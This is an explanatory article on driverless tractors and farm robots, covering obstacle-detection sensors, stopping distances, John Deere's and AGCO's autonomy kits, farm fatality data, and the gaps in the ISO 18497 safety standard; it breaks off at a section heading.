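# Autonomous agricultural machinery: technical barriers, safety assurance and the record of deployment

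## What a driverless farm machine is and what it must do safely

An autonomous farm machine is a tractor, sprayer, harvester or purpose-built robot that carries out a whole field task with no operator on board or at the controls. Like ordinary tractors, most of these machines pull, carry and power implements such as planters, sprayers and cultivators, which loosen the soil. Some makers design machines without a cab. Others sell retrofit kits of sensors, computers and controls that farmers add to existing tractors to make them driverless.

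### Automatic steering and autonomy

Many tractors have steered themselves for years, but a driver in the seat still does nearly everything else. Automatic steering, or autosteer, holds a tractor on a planned line across the field, and satellite-guided versions went on sale around the turn of the century. Its long use makes the step to autonomy look smaller than it is. In FarmingUK's *Code of practice for autonomous crop equipment planned*, which predates the Australian code of 2021, a supporter of autonomy argued that Australian farm equipment was "already operating almost autonomously" and that the open question was when to "flick the switch". Machines that do a whole field task with nobody on board reached paying customers only in the late 2010s, first as orchard sprayers, and large driverless tractors followed in the 2020s.

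The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) classifies automation by who controls each function of a machine, such as steering, braking or implement height. *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the first part of an ISO safety standard for automated farm machinery, defines a function as autonomous if it runs without an operator for the entire job, and semi-autonomous if it does so for only part of the job or only under certain conditions. A cultivator that keeps itself at a depth the operator sets is "partially automated", as is autosteer with a driver in the seat.

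Taken strictly, this definition makes a tractor semi-autonomous if it cultivates one field alone but needs a person at the wheel in the next. People ordinarily call the same tractor autonomous while it works alone. For safety, whether anyone is at the controls at a given moment matters more than which term is used.

### The driver's jobs and the sensors that take them over

Steering is the easiest of the driver's jobs to automate, because it depends mainly on knowing where the tractor is. An ordinary satellite receiver can be wrong by a metre or more. Corrected satellite positioning, often called RTK, adds a reference signal from a second receiver at a known spot. Both receivers pick up much the same errors, so the tractor can cancel them out and fix its position to within a few centimetres. A planter with that accuracy can lay rows straight enough for a mechanical weeder to pass between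 them weeks later. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seeding job that a machine may do only with this positioning, in daylight, on loamy soil and on slopes of no more than 5 degrees.

The other jobs need sight, and sometimes hearing, because a position fix, however accurate, contains no information about hazards or faults. The driver watches the ground for wet hollows and for gullies cut by overnight rain, and periodically checks the implement for problems such as a blocked seed tube or a stone wedged between two tines. The driver also watches for people, who may include a worker moving irrigation pipe, a neighbour or a child. Finally, the driver decides when to stop, which often means judging that something sounds wrong before knowing what it is.

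Makers therefore add sensors that measure the surroundings. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It works in the dark, so a sprayer can use it to follow a row of trees at night. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through dust far better than light does. This helps when a tractor is cultivating dry soil. A stereo camera is two cameras side by side. A near object shifts more between the two images than a far one, and the size of the shift gives the distance. Software can also use the images to try to tell a person at the edge of the field from a fence post.

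Lidar, radar and cameras can each miss a person. In the part of the standard on obstacle detection, ISO (2024) states that there is "no sensing technology that works perfectly in all conditions" and lists reasons. On rough ground a tractor pitches, so its laser beam hits the soil or points at the sky. A small body returns a weak radar echo. Low sun, darkness and clothing the same colour as the crop make a person hard to see in a camera image. Tall plants can hide a person from several sensors at once. A system that looks for objects above the ground may also miss holes. Software sometimes mistakes grass that the tractor could drive through for a solid obstacle and stops the machine unnecessarily. Combining sensors helps when their weaknesses differ, but it helps less when they share one, such as dust on the lenses of a camera and a lidar.

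### Zones, faults and the person at a distance

Designers base the decision to stop on areas and distances. The largest area is the autonomous operating zone, which the machine must not leave while working by itself. Its boundary may be physical or virtual, according to BSI's *Agricultural machinery and tractors*. For example, a farmer might map a wheat field as the zone and leave out the yard and the footpath.

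Two smaller areas travel with the machine. A person in the outer one, the warning zone, triggers an alarm. The machine must reach a safe state before anyone enters the inner one, the hazard zone. If someone walks towards a working mower, the horn should sound first, and the blades should stop before the person is close enough to be hurt. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) analyses a robot that treats crops with ultraviolet light and has an inner area of this kind, a "red zone". The analysis counts anyone who enters the zone as injured, and assumes sensors that can detect people more than 7 metres away.

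The distance the zones must cover depends mostly on speed. In an illustrative case, not based on measurements, a tractor travels at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second. The system needs one second to detect a person and apply the brakes, which then slow the tractor by 3 metres per second every second. The tractor covers 5.6 metres before it begins to brake and 5.6² / (2 × 3), or about 5.2 metres, while braking, a total of nearly 11 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers about another 4 metres in that time, so the sensors would have to pick that person out at about 15 metres, through any dust or crop in between. At half the speed, the tractor needs only about 4 metres to stop.

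All this assumes that the equipment works. Functional safety is the assurance that faults in a control system's hardware or software will not cause harm. For example, a driverless grain cart should stop if the cable between its computer and its brakes fails. Functional safety does not cover everything that can go wrong. A working camera may still fail to show a person hidden behind maize, and checking its wiring will not reveal that problem.

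Most driverless machines also have a remote supervisor, a person who monitors the machine from a distance and responds to its alerts, often for several machines at a time. Gary Thompson, chief operating officer of GUSS, a Californian maker of driverless orchard sprayers, told Rice Farming that one person in a pickup truck beside the field monitors up to eight sprayers on a laptop. That person can deal with a sprayer that has stopped and sent an alert, but it is much less clear whether they could notice in time that a sprayer had failed to detect someone.

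### Why the levels used for cars fit badly

Engineers usually classify driverless cars by SAE J3016, a scale of six levels from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, at which the car drives itself in all road conditions that a human driver could manage. The scale covers driving: who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who takes over when the system cannot continue. Driving is nearly all a car does, but a tractor drives in order to do other work, and that work affects how it must drive. A planter that moves too fast scatters its seed, for example, so planting limits the tractor's speed.

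Felske and colleagues, two of whom work at a subsidiary of the German machinery maker CLAAS, therefore use a diagram with one axis for the automation of driving, graded using the levels defined for cars, and another for the automation of the work process, graded using ISO's terms. A machine near the upper right corner is highly automated in both.

The diagram is useful for the machines that sit elsewhere on it. A tractor on autosteer, with a driver who sets and watches the plough, is partly automated on the driving axis and hardly at all on the other. A combine harvester that adjusts its own threshing while a person steers is the reverse. One number could not describe both machines, since the tractor needs a person to watch the implement and the combine needs one to watch the way ahead. ISO likewise decided against basing its standard on the six levels, reasoning that farm machines and their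 functions vary too much for a level to determine the right precautions.

Felske and colleagues name three further differences from cars. Farm machines have awkward shapes. A trailed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide, so the tip of its boom is at least 24 metres from the tractor's centre line and far from any sensor on the roof. The work also changes the field. A mower has standing grass on one side and cut grass on the other, and the description of its surroundings is out of date by the next pass. Finally, farm machines have an advantage over cars because they typically work at 20 km/h or less and can stop in a short distance.

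Neither axis of the diagram measures how well a machine detects people, so a place in the upper right corner is not evidence that it does so well. Detection matters even when a tractor is standing still, because its implement may be running, and good driving does not protect a person who reaches into it.

### How farm machines kill, and what changes without a driver

Farming was already dangerous before driverless machines. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, put the rate of fatal injury in agriculture, forestry and fishing at 8.09 per 100,000 workers in the year to March 2026, against 0.37 across all industries. The figure is provisional and rests on 22 deaths, so one bad accident can change it noticeably. *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) also gives a five-year average, which is steadier and is 21 times the average for all industries.

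The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* gives 19.4 deaths per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers in 2024 among farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers, and 19.0 among most other agricultural workers. The rate for all American workers was 3.3. The American farm rates are more than twice the British one, but the two countries' figures are not directly comparable. The British count leaves out accidents on public roads, which the American count includes, and it combines farmers with foresters and fishers. The British rate is also based on the number of workers, whereas the American rate adjusts for the hours they work. All these rates cover every cause of death, from falls to cattle, so they set an upper limit on the deaths that better machines could prevent.

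Farm machines kill people in a few recurring ways. A tractor has a high centre of gravity, and on a slope or at the edge of a ditch it can roll over and crush the driver. Tractors also run over drivers who have fallen or climbed down from a moving machine, and bystanders whom the driver cannot see. Being struck by a moving vehicle accounted for 23% of worker deaths in Britain's agricultural sector over the past five years. Entanglement often involves the power take-off, the spinning shaft that carries engine power to the implement. At a standard speed of 540 turns a minute, or nine a second, the shaft can wind in a loose sleeve before the wearer can pull away. HSE counted 29 people killed in the sector in 2025/26, including seven members of the public, three of whom were children.

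Removing the driver prevents some of this harm. Nobody is on board to be injured if a tractor overturns, to fall from the seat, or to be exposed to the mist from a sprayer.

The effect on run-overs is harder to judge, because people on the ground are still exposed. A ring of cameras may detect a child whom a tired driver looking back at the plough would miss, but it may also miss someone whom a driver would have spotted through the dust. The risk of entanglement hardly changes, because people get caught when they walk up to a machine to clear a blockage, hitch an implement or grease a bearing, and a driverless tractor still needs all of that done.

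A driverless machine may need some kinds of human attention more often, which creates new dangers. When it stops for no visible reason, somebody has to go and look, and that person must be able to trust that it will not start again. A positioning error can also put the machine somewhere other than where its map shows it. Purpose-built robots can be dangerous even when they are smaller than a tractor. The orchard vehicle in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) weighs 1.9 tonnes fully loaded and has a top speed of 3 metres per second, and its developers treated both the vehicle and its moving picking and pollinating parts as capable of crushing a person.

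This partly explains why the two sides in California's dispute over driverless tractors seem to be arguing about different people. The Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* reports that labour advocates fear for workers near the machines, while technology leaders expect the machines to make farm work safer. The technology leaders' case is strongest for the driver rather than for the bystanders who concern the advocates.

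In *Analysis of Injuries Caused by Machines in Agriculture*, Sullivan, Aby and Weichelt estimate the share of farm machinery deaths that full automation would prevent. They took fatal accidents from AgInjuryNews, a collection of media and public reports, and used earlier literature and expert opinion to identify the kinds that automation would prevent. These made up 31% of the deaths in the machine categories they had validated (95% confidence interval 25% to 39%).

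The interval accounts for the size of the sample but not for the chance that the experts judged wrongly. Sullivan and colleagues also compared their collection with the official American count. The two ranked the machines involved in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.36 for the kind of event, such as an overturn or a run-over. This weakens the estimate, because the kind of event determines whether automation would have helped.

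Still, it is plausible as a first guess that replacing conventional machines with driverless ones could prevent about a third of the deaths. Any deaths the new machines caused would offset that benefit, and nobody can yet estimate how many there would be, because the machines have so far worked mostly away from people. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* reports that the head of California's workplace safety agency dismissed a long trial of driverless tractors for this reason.

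## Tillage without a driver: John Deere's camera tractors and AGCO's OutRun kit

Tillage means loosening the soil and mixing in the remains of the last crop. It takes a large tractor many hours in an open field, usually with nobody else there. John Deere, the American machinery maker, introduced a driverless tractor for the job in 2022 and has since moved to a camera kit that also fits tractors already on farms. AGCO, the American owner of the Fendt and Massey Ferguson brands, sells a rival retrofit kit called OutRun.

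### Why tillage came first

The main attraction is timing. Farmers till in autumn, when they are also harvesting, or in spring, just before they plant. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), Michael Porter, who manages marketing for Deere's large tractors, describes a farmer who drives the combine or hauls grain while the tractor tills alone. Murphy (2026), in *PTx Expands Autonomous Farming Tech with New OutRun Tillage Updates*, reports similar reasoning from PTx, the AGCO business that makes OutRun. A PTx marketing manager also told Precision Farming Dealer that several growers would have put off a tillage pass without the kit. These accounts all come from companies selling the equipment, though harvest and tillage do compete for farmers' time.

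Tillage is also forgiving. Deere's engineers saw it as time-consuming but low-skilled work, according to ASME's *Driverless Tractor for Hands-Off Farming*. The tractor has no standing crop to flatten and no seed or chemical to refill. If it misses a strip, the farmer can till it the next day, but a strip missed during planting may stay bare until harvest.

Driverless tillage is weakest at checking the work. Ben White, who visited the 2023 Agritechnica machinery show in Germany, told GroundCover, an Australian magazine for grain growers, that a driverless tractor could tow an implement with no way of detecting whether the implement was working properly. In tillage, such a fault usually leaves a badly worked patch of soil.

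### From the field boundary to the first pass

Each job starts with a map. According to PTx's *Autonomous Retrofit Kit*, an OutRun user drives once around the edge of the field to record the boundary, then checks it on a screen and chooses a path plan. Deere's customers use a field they have already mapped in the company's software. The boundary encloses the autonomous operating zone, but the map keeps the tractor away only from hazards that somebody has marked. If the farmer forgets to mark a pond or a power pole, the tractor's sensors have to detect it.

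The path plan typically fills the field with parallel passes, spaced slightly closer than the implement's width so that they overlap, and adds a turn at each end. A person drives the tractor to its starting point, sets up the job and climbs down. According to John Deere, the tractor then scans its surroundings, signals "all clear" if it detects no obstacle, and begins.

Deere steers the tractor with AutoTrac, the autosteer system it has sold for about 20 years. The implement also carries a satellite receiver, because a wide tool can drift downhill on a slope and cut the corner in a turn. Porter, in AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying*, says that Deere needs to know where the tool is "at all times". Satellite positioning has no part in protecting people, which OEM Off-Highway's *Deere's Autonomous Ag Tractor* (2025) describes as the function of a separate system that relies on the cameras.

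### Measuring distance with cameras

The 2022 tractor had six pairs of stereo cameras. Three pairs sat on its nose, and three on the cab covered the left, the right and the rear, as Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) reports. Loukili and Davis (2023), in *Doing More with Less*, a presentation by two Deere engineers, give the formula that turns an object's shift between the two images into a distance:

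D = f × B / d

Here D is the distance to the object, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and d is the shift in pixels.

The formula shows why the distance to faraway objects is hard to measure accurately. Suppose, for illustration, that the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 centimetres apart. An object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels, and one 24 metres away shifts by only 12.5. If the software measures the shift one pixel too small, it places the nearer object about 0.3 metres too far away and the more distant one about 2 metres too far. A tractor's shaking can twist a camera in its mount, and a twist of 0.06 degrees is enough to produce an error of that size.

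Moving the cameras further apart increases the shift between their images, which makes the distance estimate more accurate, but it also makes the cameras' angles harder to hold steady. Deere says it ran into this limit with its first tractor. Its later kit has 16 single cameras in four pods on the cab roof, with at least three cameras covering each part of the view. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025) reports that software recalculates the position and angle of every camera for every frame, so the mounts no longer need to be perfectly rigid. Deere says this increased the range from 16 to 24 metres and let the tractor pull implements twice as wide.

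The tractor can also drive 40% faster, at up to 12 miles (19 kilometres) an hour, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *CES 2025*. Assuming the same braking as in the previous section's example, it would need about 10 metres to stop from that speed on level, dry ground. The cameras' range of 24 metres is more than twice that distance, but they sit well behind the tractor's nose, which reduces the margin. The software would reduce it further if it did not detect an object as soon as it came into range.

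Willy Pell, chief executive of Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that developed the system, told the magazine that Deere left out lidar because cameras alone are cheaper and easier to put on tractors in large numbers. *Real-time windrow detection from onboard tractor sensors for automated following* (Gunreben, Heider and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for relying on stereo cameras at short range. In stereo and lidar data recorded from a tractor during baling, the two kinds of distance measurement agreed closely between 4 and 10 metres, with a score of 0.965 ± 0.021. But the target was a windrow, a long ridge of cut forage, rather than a person. The error in stereo distance also grows roughly with the square of the distance, so it would be nearly six times as large at 24 metres as at 10.

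Deere uses lidar on its orchard tractor because trees interfere with satellite signals and make obstacles harder to tell from their surroundings. Lidar may also help train open-field tractors that are sold without it. Igino Cafiero, who directs Deere's autonomy work for high-value crops, told a California advisory committee that simulation could supplement field trials. Agri-Pulse adds that a recent Deere paper supports using lidar in training across a variety of scenarios. The usual method is to mount a lidar beside the cameras on a test vehicle and use its distance measurements as the correct answers while training a neural network to estimate distance from images. The trained network then needs only the cameras.

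### What makes the tractor stop

Once the software has the distances, it must identify what is in view. The 2022 tractor used a neural network that took each pixel's colour and distance and sorted the pixel into one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects and implement. Large objects included vehicles, animals, buildings and rocks. The tractor stopped if anything other than ground or its own plough appeared within about 10 metres, a distance Deere called the "safety bubble".

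This design has a safety advantage because the network only has to recognise a person as something the tractor cannot drive over, so an unfamiliar object should also make the tractor stop. The dangerous mistakes are those that put a person into a class the tractor ignores. The network might classify someone lying in stubble as ground, or someone leaning over the plough as part of the plough.

Deere trained the network on images from nearly 20 American states, where its staff had collected more than 200 million stereo pairs. Published collections are far smaller. *FieldSAFE* (Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues, 2017) contains about two hours of recordings from a mower in Denmark, though it includes data from six kinds of sensor and labels every obstacle, including people and mannequins. Deere has not published how often its trained network misses obstacles or stops falsely, and the size of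 its collection is not evidence of either rate.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. The software stops the tractor when its confidence that a patch of the image is not ground passes a threshold. Lowering that threshold reduces the number of people it fails to detect but causes more stops for dust, weeds and shadows. Suppose six pairs of cameras each produce three images a second over a ten-hour day. That makes 648,000 images, so even if only one in 100,000 triggers a false stop, the tractor will halt six or seven times a day.

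One remedy is to wait for a second image before stopping, since a drifting leaf will probably have moved on by then, but the tractor keeps moving while it waits. The 2022 tractor processed three frames a second and, judging by the later speed increase, drove at up to about 14 km/h, so it would have travelled up to another 1.3 metres. Faster processing shortens this distance. Deere says its current system processes an image in about 100 milliseconds, during which a tractor at 19 km/h moves about half a metre.

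Gaurav Bansal, a director of engineering at Blue River, said the 2022 tractor performed better in the dark because its own lights are more consistent than the sun. But the lights also attracted insects, and Pell recalled that a single moth could stop the 40,000-pound machine. Deere's developers had not thought to include insects in the training data. Adding them should prevent these false stops, but the developers then have to check that the network has not become worse at detecting real objects that look pale and blurred under the lights.

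How the software calculates distance affects the balance too. The older method, block matching, compares small patches of the two images and leaves a gap where it finds no reliable match. A neural network can estimate a distance for every pixel. Loukili and Davis conclude that the neural method can be more precise but is more likely to be wrong where confidence is low. A gap is safer than a wrong distance if the software treats the gap as a possible obstacle, but doing so will cause more false stops.

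### The remote check and the restart

False stops are tolerable only if somebody can clear them quickly. When the 2022 tractor stopped, it sent its images over the internet to several people, who reviewed them independently. If they all agreed that nothing was there, they restarted the tractor. Bansal said this took about 23 seconds. At that speed, clearing seven false stops a day would take less than three minutes, compared with three and a half hours if each one required a half-hour trip to the field.

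If the reviewers confirmed an obstacle, the farmer received an alert and could either send the tractor around the object, leaving a small area untilled, or go to the field and move it. Porter described the same choice for the later kit. In the 2025 account in OEM Off-Highway, the tractor still pauses and sends an image when its software cannot classify something, but "the farmer or operator" decides, and the article does not mention the panel of reviewers.

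A remote person decides on the images that are hardest for Deere's software, so the system's safety depends partly on that person's judgement. Deere's chief technology officer, Jahmy Hindman, has said that the system is fully autonomous and not "augmented" by a teleoperator, which is fair if a teleoperator means someone who drives the tractor from a distance.

Using several reviewers helps less than independent checks would, because they all look at the same picture. If two people each wrongly clear one image in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same image only once in 10,000 times. But dust that hides a child from one reviewer probably hides the child from the other. A reviewer who clears harmless images all day may also start to expect the next one to be harmless. Remote review therefore works best for sorting out the tractor's false alarms, and it can't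 catch an obstacle that the tractor didn't stop for.

### OutRun's sensors, price and limits

AGCO first sold OutRun for grain carts, which carry grain away from a combine, and then extended it to tillage. Farm Show's *Retrofit Turns Tractors Autonomous* describes the 2024 version, which had corrected satellite positioning, radar for dusty conditions and lidar for the dark. It responded to obstacles more gradually than Deere's system. The tractor slowed down first, which gave a deer, for example, time to run off, and stopped only if the obstacle stayed in its path.

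The kit now also has cameras, which limit the width of the implement. Garvey (2026), in *OutRun tillage automation system released*, reports a maximum of about 55 feet (17 metres), so the cameras must cover more than 8 metres on each side of the tractor's centre line. John Deere (2026) offers field cultivators up to 69 feet (21 metres) wide that are ready for driverless work.

PTx allows the kit to do several simple field jobs, including tillage, rolling and harrowing, and the kit raises and lowers the implement automatically. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026), written for British farmers, likewise describes OutRun as a "digital driver" for a simple field task that needs little human input. Farmers can use tillage tools of any brand but have less choice of tractor. AGCO began with Deere's 8R series, added the Fendt 900 and planned to add the larger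 Fendt 1000 in autumn 2026.

The OutRun hardware costs $50,000 to $60,000 and the service another $15,000 a year, according to a PTx manager cited in *Agco autonomous farm equipment rig ready for limited release* (Manitoba Co-operator, 2025). The Canadian article does not specify the currency. The annual fee covers positioning corrections, a Starlink satellite internet connection and computing. Over five years, the hardware and service cost $125,000 to $135,000, not including the tractor.

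The remote supervisor does not have to stay near the field. PTx says a farmer can watch live video from all around the tractor and respond to alerts "from anywhere in the world". Porter suggests that a Deere customer could start the machine in spring, then go home and sleep while it tills through the night. However, someone asleep at home cannot quickly reach a tractor that needs help.

Kyle Ledford, who farms with his family in Illinois, used OutRun with a chisel plough on 1,200 acres (about 490 hectares), apparently in autumn 2025. In AgWeb's *Solving the Labor Gap*, he recalls few problems. The tractor came too close to the boundary and stopped three or four times, or about once every 300 to 400 acres, and each time somebody had to drive to the field and restart the system. He remained wary of sending the tractor into fields with wet spots.

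### Slopes, mud, gullies and dust

Wet spots are one of several hazards that a driver handles without much thought. An indoor robot can assume the floor is flat and treat anything above it as an obstacle, but in a field full of ruts and clods, software that stops for every low stump will also stop for ridges of soil. The calculations below use round numbers for illustration.

Slopes affect both steering and braking. If a tractor leans 5 degrees to one side, a satellite antenna 3.5 metres above the ground shifts about 30 centimetres downhill relative to the wheels. Without a tilt sensor to correct for this, the tractor would drive off its intended path. On a descent, gravity works against the brakes. A tractor that could brake from 19 km/h in 4.7 metres on level ground would need about 6.5 metres on a 5-degree descent, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage.

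Tyres lose grip on wet ground. If the wheels turn fast enough for 10 km/h but the tractor advances at only 8 km/h, the wheel slip is 20%. Some slip is normal when pulling a heavy implement, but if it rises sharply, the tyres start to dig in. A driver feels this and lifts the implement before the tractor sinks. A computer can detect it by comparing wheel speed with the tractor's speed measured by satellite positioning, but by then the tractor may already be stuck. Cameras give little warning because a dry crust can hide soft soil.

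A gully cut by rainwater is hard to detect from a distance because a camera 3.5 metres above the ground views it at a shallow angle, so the near edge hides nearly everything below it. If the gully is half a metre wide and 24 metres away, only the top 7 centimetres of its far wall are visible, whether it is 10 centimetres or a metre deep. At 10 metres, about 17 centimetres are visible, but a tractor at full speed then has barely enough room to stop.

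Standing water may look like ground, or like sky if it reflects the clouds, and an image does not show its depth. Wires are hard to detect because they are thin. At 20 metres, a 3-millimetre fence wire is about a seventh of a pixel wide in the example camera used earlier. Stereo cameras mounted side by side also have trouble with horizontal wires, because every part of the wire looks the same and the software cannot match points between the two images. The safest course is to mark wires, ponds and known gullies on the map, but the map will not show a gully that formed overnight.

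Dust gathers behind the implement, in view of the rear cameras. A following wind can also blow it over the front cameras, and after a turn the tractor may drive back through its own dust cloud. Radar would still work in the dust, but Deere's kit for open fields depends on cameras. Dirt on the lens is also a problem, and Loukili and Davis note that it can be hard to detect, especially if it is translucent. They suggest mapping the affected part of the image so that the software can estimate how much of the view is obscured.

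A tractor can also lose its satellite signal, for example beside tall trees. The design in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) kept a simulated tractor on course through a 20-second loss by using lidar to follow crop rows. At 19 km/h, a tractor covers more than 100 metres in that time. Bare soil has no rows to follow, so the method would not apply directly to tillage. Deere's cameras could still detect people if the tractor lost its position, but the mapped boundary would become unreliable.

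A tractor that loses its data link can keep working with a stored map, as PTx said of the 2024 version of OutRun, but nobody can view its images or clear a false stop remotely. Deere's tractors switch between the mobile network and Starlink, an optional extra, to use whichever signal is stronger. Even so, FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) lists poor rural connectivity among the obstacles to adoption.

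### How much land the tractors have worked

Deere expected to ship more than ten of its first driverless tractors in autumn 2022. In the later kit's first season, about 15 customers had used it on 35 tractors by January 2025, and paying pilot customers had worked more than 50,000 acres (about 20,000 hectares), according to the company's own counts, given by Blue River's director of engineering.

Since then Deere has made the system much more widely available while publishing less about its use. It released the kit in February 2025 for several recent models of its large tractors (John Deere, 2025). Fitting it to an older tractor takes about eight hours. Besides cameras, the parts needed include a brake controller and valve, a larger alternator and a back-up alarm, according to Future Farming. In September 2025 Porter said that the kit was for corn and soybean fields in the Midwest, and predicted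 that the autumn would be the "biggest season yet". Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025) called 2025 the first season in which many farmers could watch the technology work at scale. Neither account gives the number of tractors or acres.

Farm Equipment reports that in August 2026 Deere told investors about nearly 1.2 million connected machines and more than 520 million "engaged acres". Those totals cover equipment that sends data to Deere's software, most of it with a driver on board, and the report includes no separate figure for driverless tillage.

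AGCO tested its tillage kit in 2025 and expected a full commercial launch in late 2026. AGCO's *OutRun™* (2026) announces an engineering prize and a goal of autonomy throughout the crop cycle by 2030, but does not mention any sales. According to AgWeb's article on the Ledfords, very few farms use autonomous technology.

Neither company has published the hours its tractors have worked without a driver, but Deere's 50,000 acres allow a rough estimate. A 40-foot implement moving at 8 miles an hour covers about 33 acres an hour, after deducting 15% for turns and overlap. At that rate, 50,000 acres would take about 1,500 hours. A slower tractor with a narrower implement might take twice as long.

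That is very little experience from which to judge safety. The death rate among American farmers and ranchers is about one per 10 million hours worked. Even if driverless hours have grown a hundredfold over the 2025 and 2026 seasons, a record without deaths would not show that the tractors are safer than drivers.

Close calls happen far more often than deaths, so investigators could learn more from them in less time. John Shutske, an agricultural safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin, told the California committee that knowing how long a machine has run without an incident is different from knowing how it avoided one. He wants manufacturers to record what their machines encounter and how the machines respond. Deere's routine of stopping the tractor and sending an image for review probably generates some of that information already, but it would leave out any obstacle the cameras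 missed.

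## The international safety standard, ISO 18497, and what it leaves unproved

Makers of autonomous machines lack long accident records, so they have to use design and testing to argue that the machines are safe. The main international standard for that argument, ISO 18497, sets out the dangers a designer must deal with and the kinds of evidence a maker must collect. Its requirement on detecting people does not specify how often a machine may miss one.

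### From one document to four parts

The first edition of ISO 18497, published in 2018, was a single document on "highly automated" machines. It covered tractors and other machines that did not need an operator on board for their main controls, and only in field operations. The 2024 edition also covers partially automated machines, such as a tractor on autosteer.

The new edition has four parts. Part 1 defines terms and gives general design principles for matters such as starting up, switching modes, sounding alarms and responding to faults. Part 2 covers obstacle protection, including the sensors and software that detect people. Part 3 covers the systems that keep a machine inside its autonomous operating zone, and Part 4 covers how to check that a design follows the principles.

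Part 3 is titled *Autonomous operating zones*, but ISO excludes the zone itself from its scope, including the zone's location and type of boundary. A tractor that never crosses its boundary can therefore satisfy Part 3 even if the farmer has drawn that boundary across a footpath.

ISO 18497 is deliberately general. It is a type B standard, which covers one aspect of safety across many machines. Type A standards set out basic concepts for all machinery, and type C standards give detailed requirements for one kind of machine. ISO says type C standards are necessary, and where they exist, their requirements take precedence over those in ISO 18497.

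ISO rejected the car industry's six levels of automation, and the standard's own terms are not grades. ISO notes that "partially automated" is "not a level or a category of a machine". ISO 18497 leaves it to a type C standard for mowers, for example, to set how close a person may come to a driverless mower's blades.

Until such a standard exists for a particular machine, its maker has to work out the details through a risk assessment. That assessment also determines how much of ISO 18497 applies, because the principles cover only hazards the maker has found to be significant. A maker who wrongly assumed that nobody would enter a remote field could leave out obstacle protection and still believe the design followed the standard.

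The 2024 edition does not apply to machines built before its publication in July 2024, so it does not cover Deere's first driverless tractors. Whether it covers retrofit kits is less clear. ISO excludes "systems applied to agricultural machinery and tractors put into use before" publication, which could mean only kits already in use by then, or any kit on a tractor already in use. The German version excludes only systems that went into service before publication. On that reading, the standard applies to a kit that a farmer adds to a 2020 tractor in 2026, but not to the tractor itself.

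### What counts as evidence

Part 4 recognises five ways to check a design. Inspection means looking and listening without special equipment. Measurement compares a physical value, such as the loudness of a horn, with a limit. A test runs the machine or one of its components in normal and abnormal conditions, for example with a sensor deliberately disconnected. Simulation does the same on a computer. Analysis combines the results with a study of the design, for instance by working out each way a brake valve could fail and what would happen as a result.

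ISO 18497 sets minimum methods for verifying each requirement. A warning light needs only inspection, while the machine's response to faults needs simulation and analysis. The maker must use both tests and simulation to show that the machine avoids missed and late detections.

Validation includes judging whether those tests and simulations were "appropriate", but the binding text specifies neither a number of trials nor a pass mark. That text fills five pages. The 31 pages of annexes that follow cover the properties of people and objects, environmental influences, test objects and test procedures, but all of them are "informative", meaning they are guidance, not requirements. One maker could run 5,000 detection trials in dust and rain, another could run a few dozen on a dry afternoon, and both could call their tests appropriate.

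The *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) from ARRNet, a British network on the regulation of farm robots, has testers record the distance at which the robot detects an obstacle, its reaction time and its final clearance in every trial. They also count missed and false detections. With enough trials, a buyer or regulator could calculate error rates from these records if the maker released them.

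### The obstacle test

The obstacle test associated with ISO 18497 uses a water-filled, olive-green dummy in place of a person. The human body is mostly water, so the dummy should reflect radar in a similar way, and olive green is hard for a camera to pick out against a crop. ISO (2024) lists colour, density and dielectric behaviour, which affects how strongly an object reflects radar, among the properties to consider when developing tests.

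The dummy goes in five positions across the machine's path, at these distances from the centre line:

0

±(Lw/2 − R)

±(Lw/2 + 3Δtr + R)

Lw is the machine's width, R is the dummy's radius, and Δtr is evidently the tracking error, or how far the machine strays sideways from its planned line. For example, with a machine 6 metres wide, a dummy with a radius of 20 centimetres and a tracking error of 5 centimetres, the dummy stands on the centre line and at 2.8 metres and 3.35 metres to either side of it.

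At 2.8 metres, the dummy is just inside the edge of the machine's path, so the machine would hit it unless it stopped. At 3.35 metres, the nearest part of the dummy is 15 centimetres outside the path, so the machine should miss it even if it strays by three times its usual error. Tests at these outer positions can show whether a machine stops for things it would not have hit, and whether it steers as accurately as its maker says.

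Slides from the University of California, Davis, use Lw for both the working width and the track width, which is the distance between the left and right wheels. If Lw is the track width, and a tractor with a 2-metre track pulls the 6-metre implement, the outermost positions directly in front of the implement are 1.35 metres from the centre line. The test would then miss about the outer 1.4 metres on each side. For a machine that is wider than its wheels, only the working width makes sense.

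Very wide machines are even harder to protect. With a 48-metre sprayer, the dummy just inside the tip of the boom stands 23.8 metres from the centre line. At that distance to the side, a tractor-mounted sensor with a 24-metre range, like Deere's cameras, would reach only about 3 metres ahead. The boom trails behind the tractor, which adds a few metres of warning, but a maker would probably need sensors on the boom as well.

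Five successful stops are weak evidence of reliability. A machine that missed the dummy 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of detecting it in all five of five independent trials. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss. Even that result would apply only to the dummy, in the conditions of the test.

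A dummy also represents only one kind of person. Felske and colleagues argue that tests should reflect realistic variation in skin tone, body size, clothing and behaviour. But because a dummy is the same every time, testers can use it to compare two machines, or one machine before and after a software update.

### How far ahead the sensors must reach

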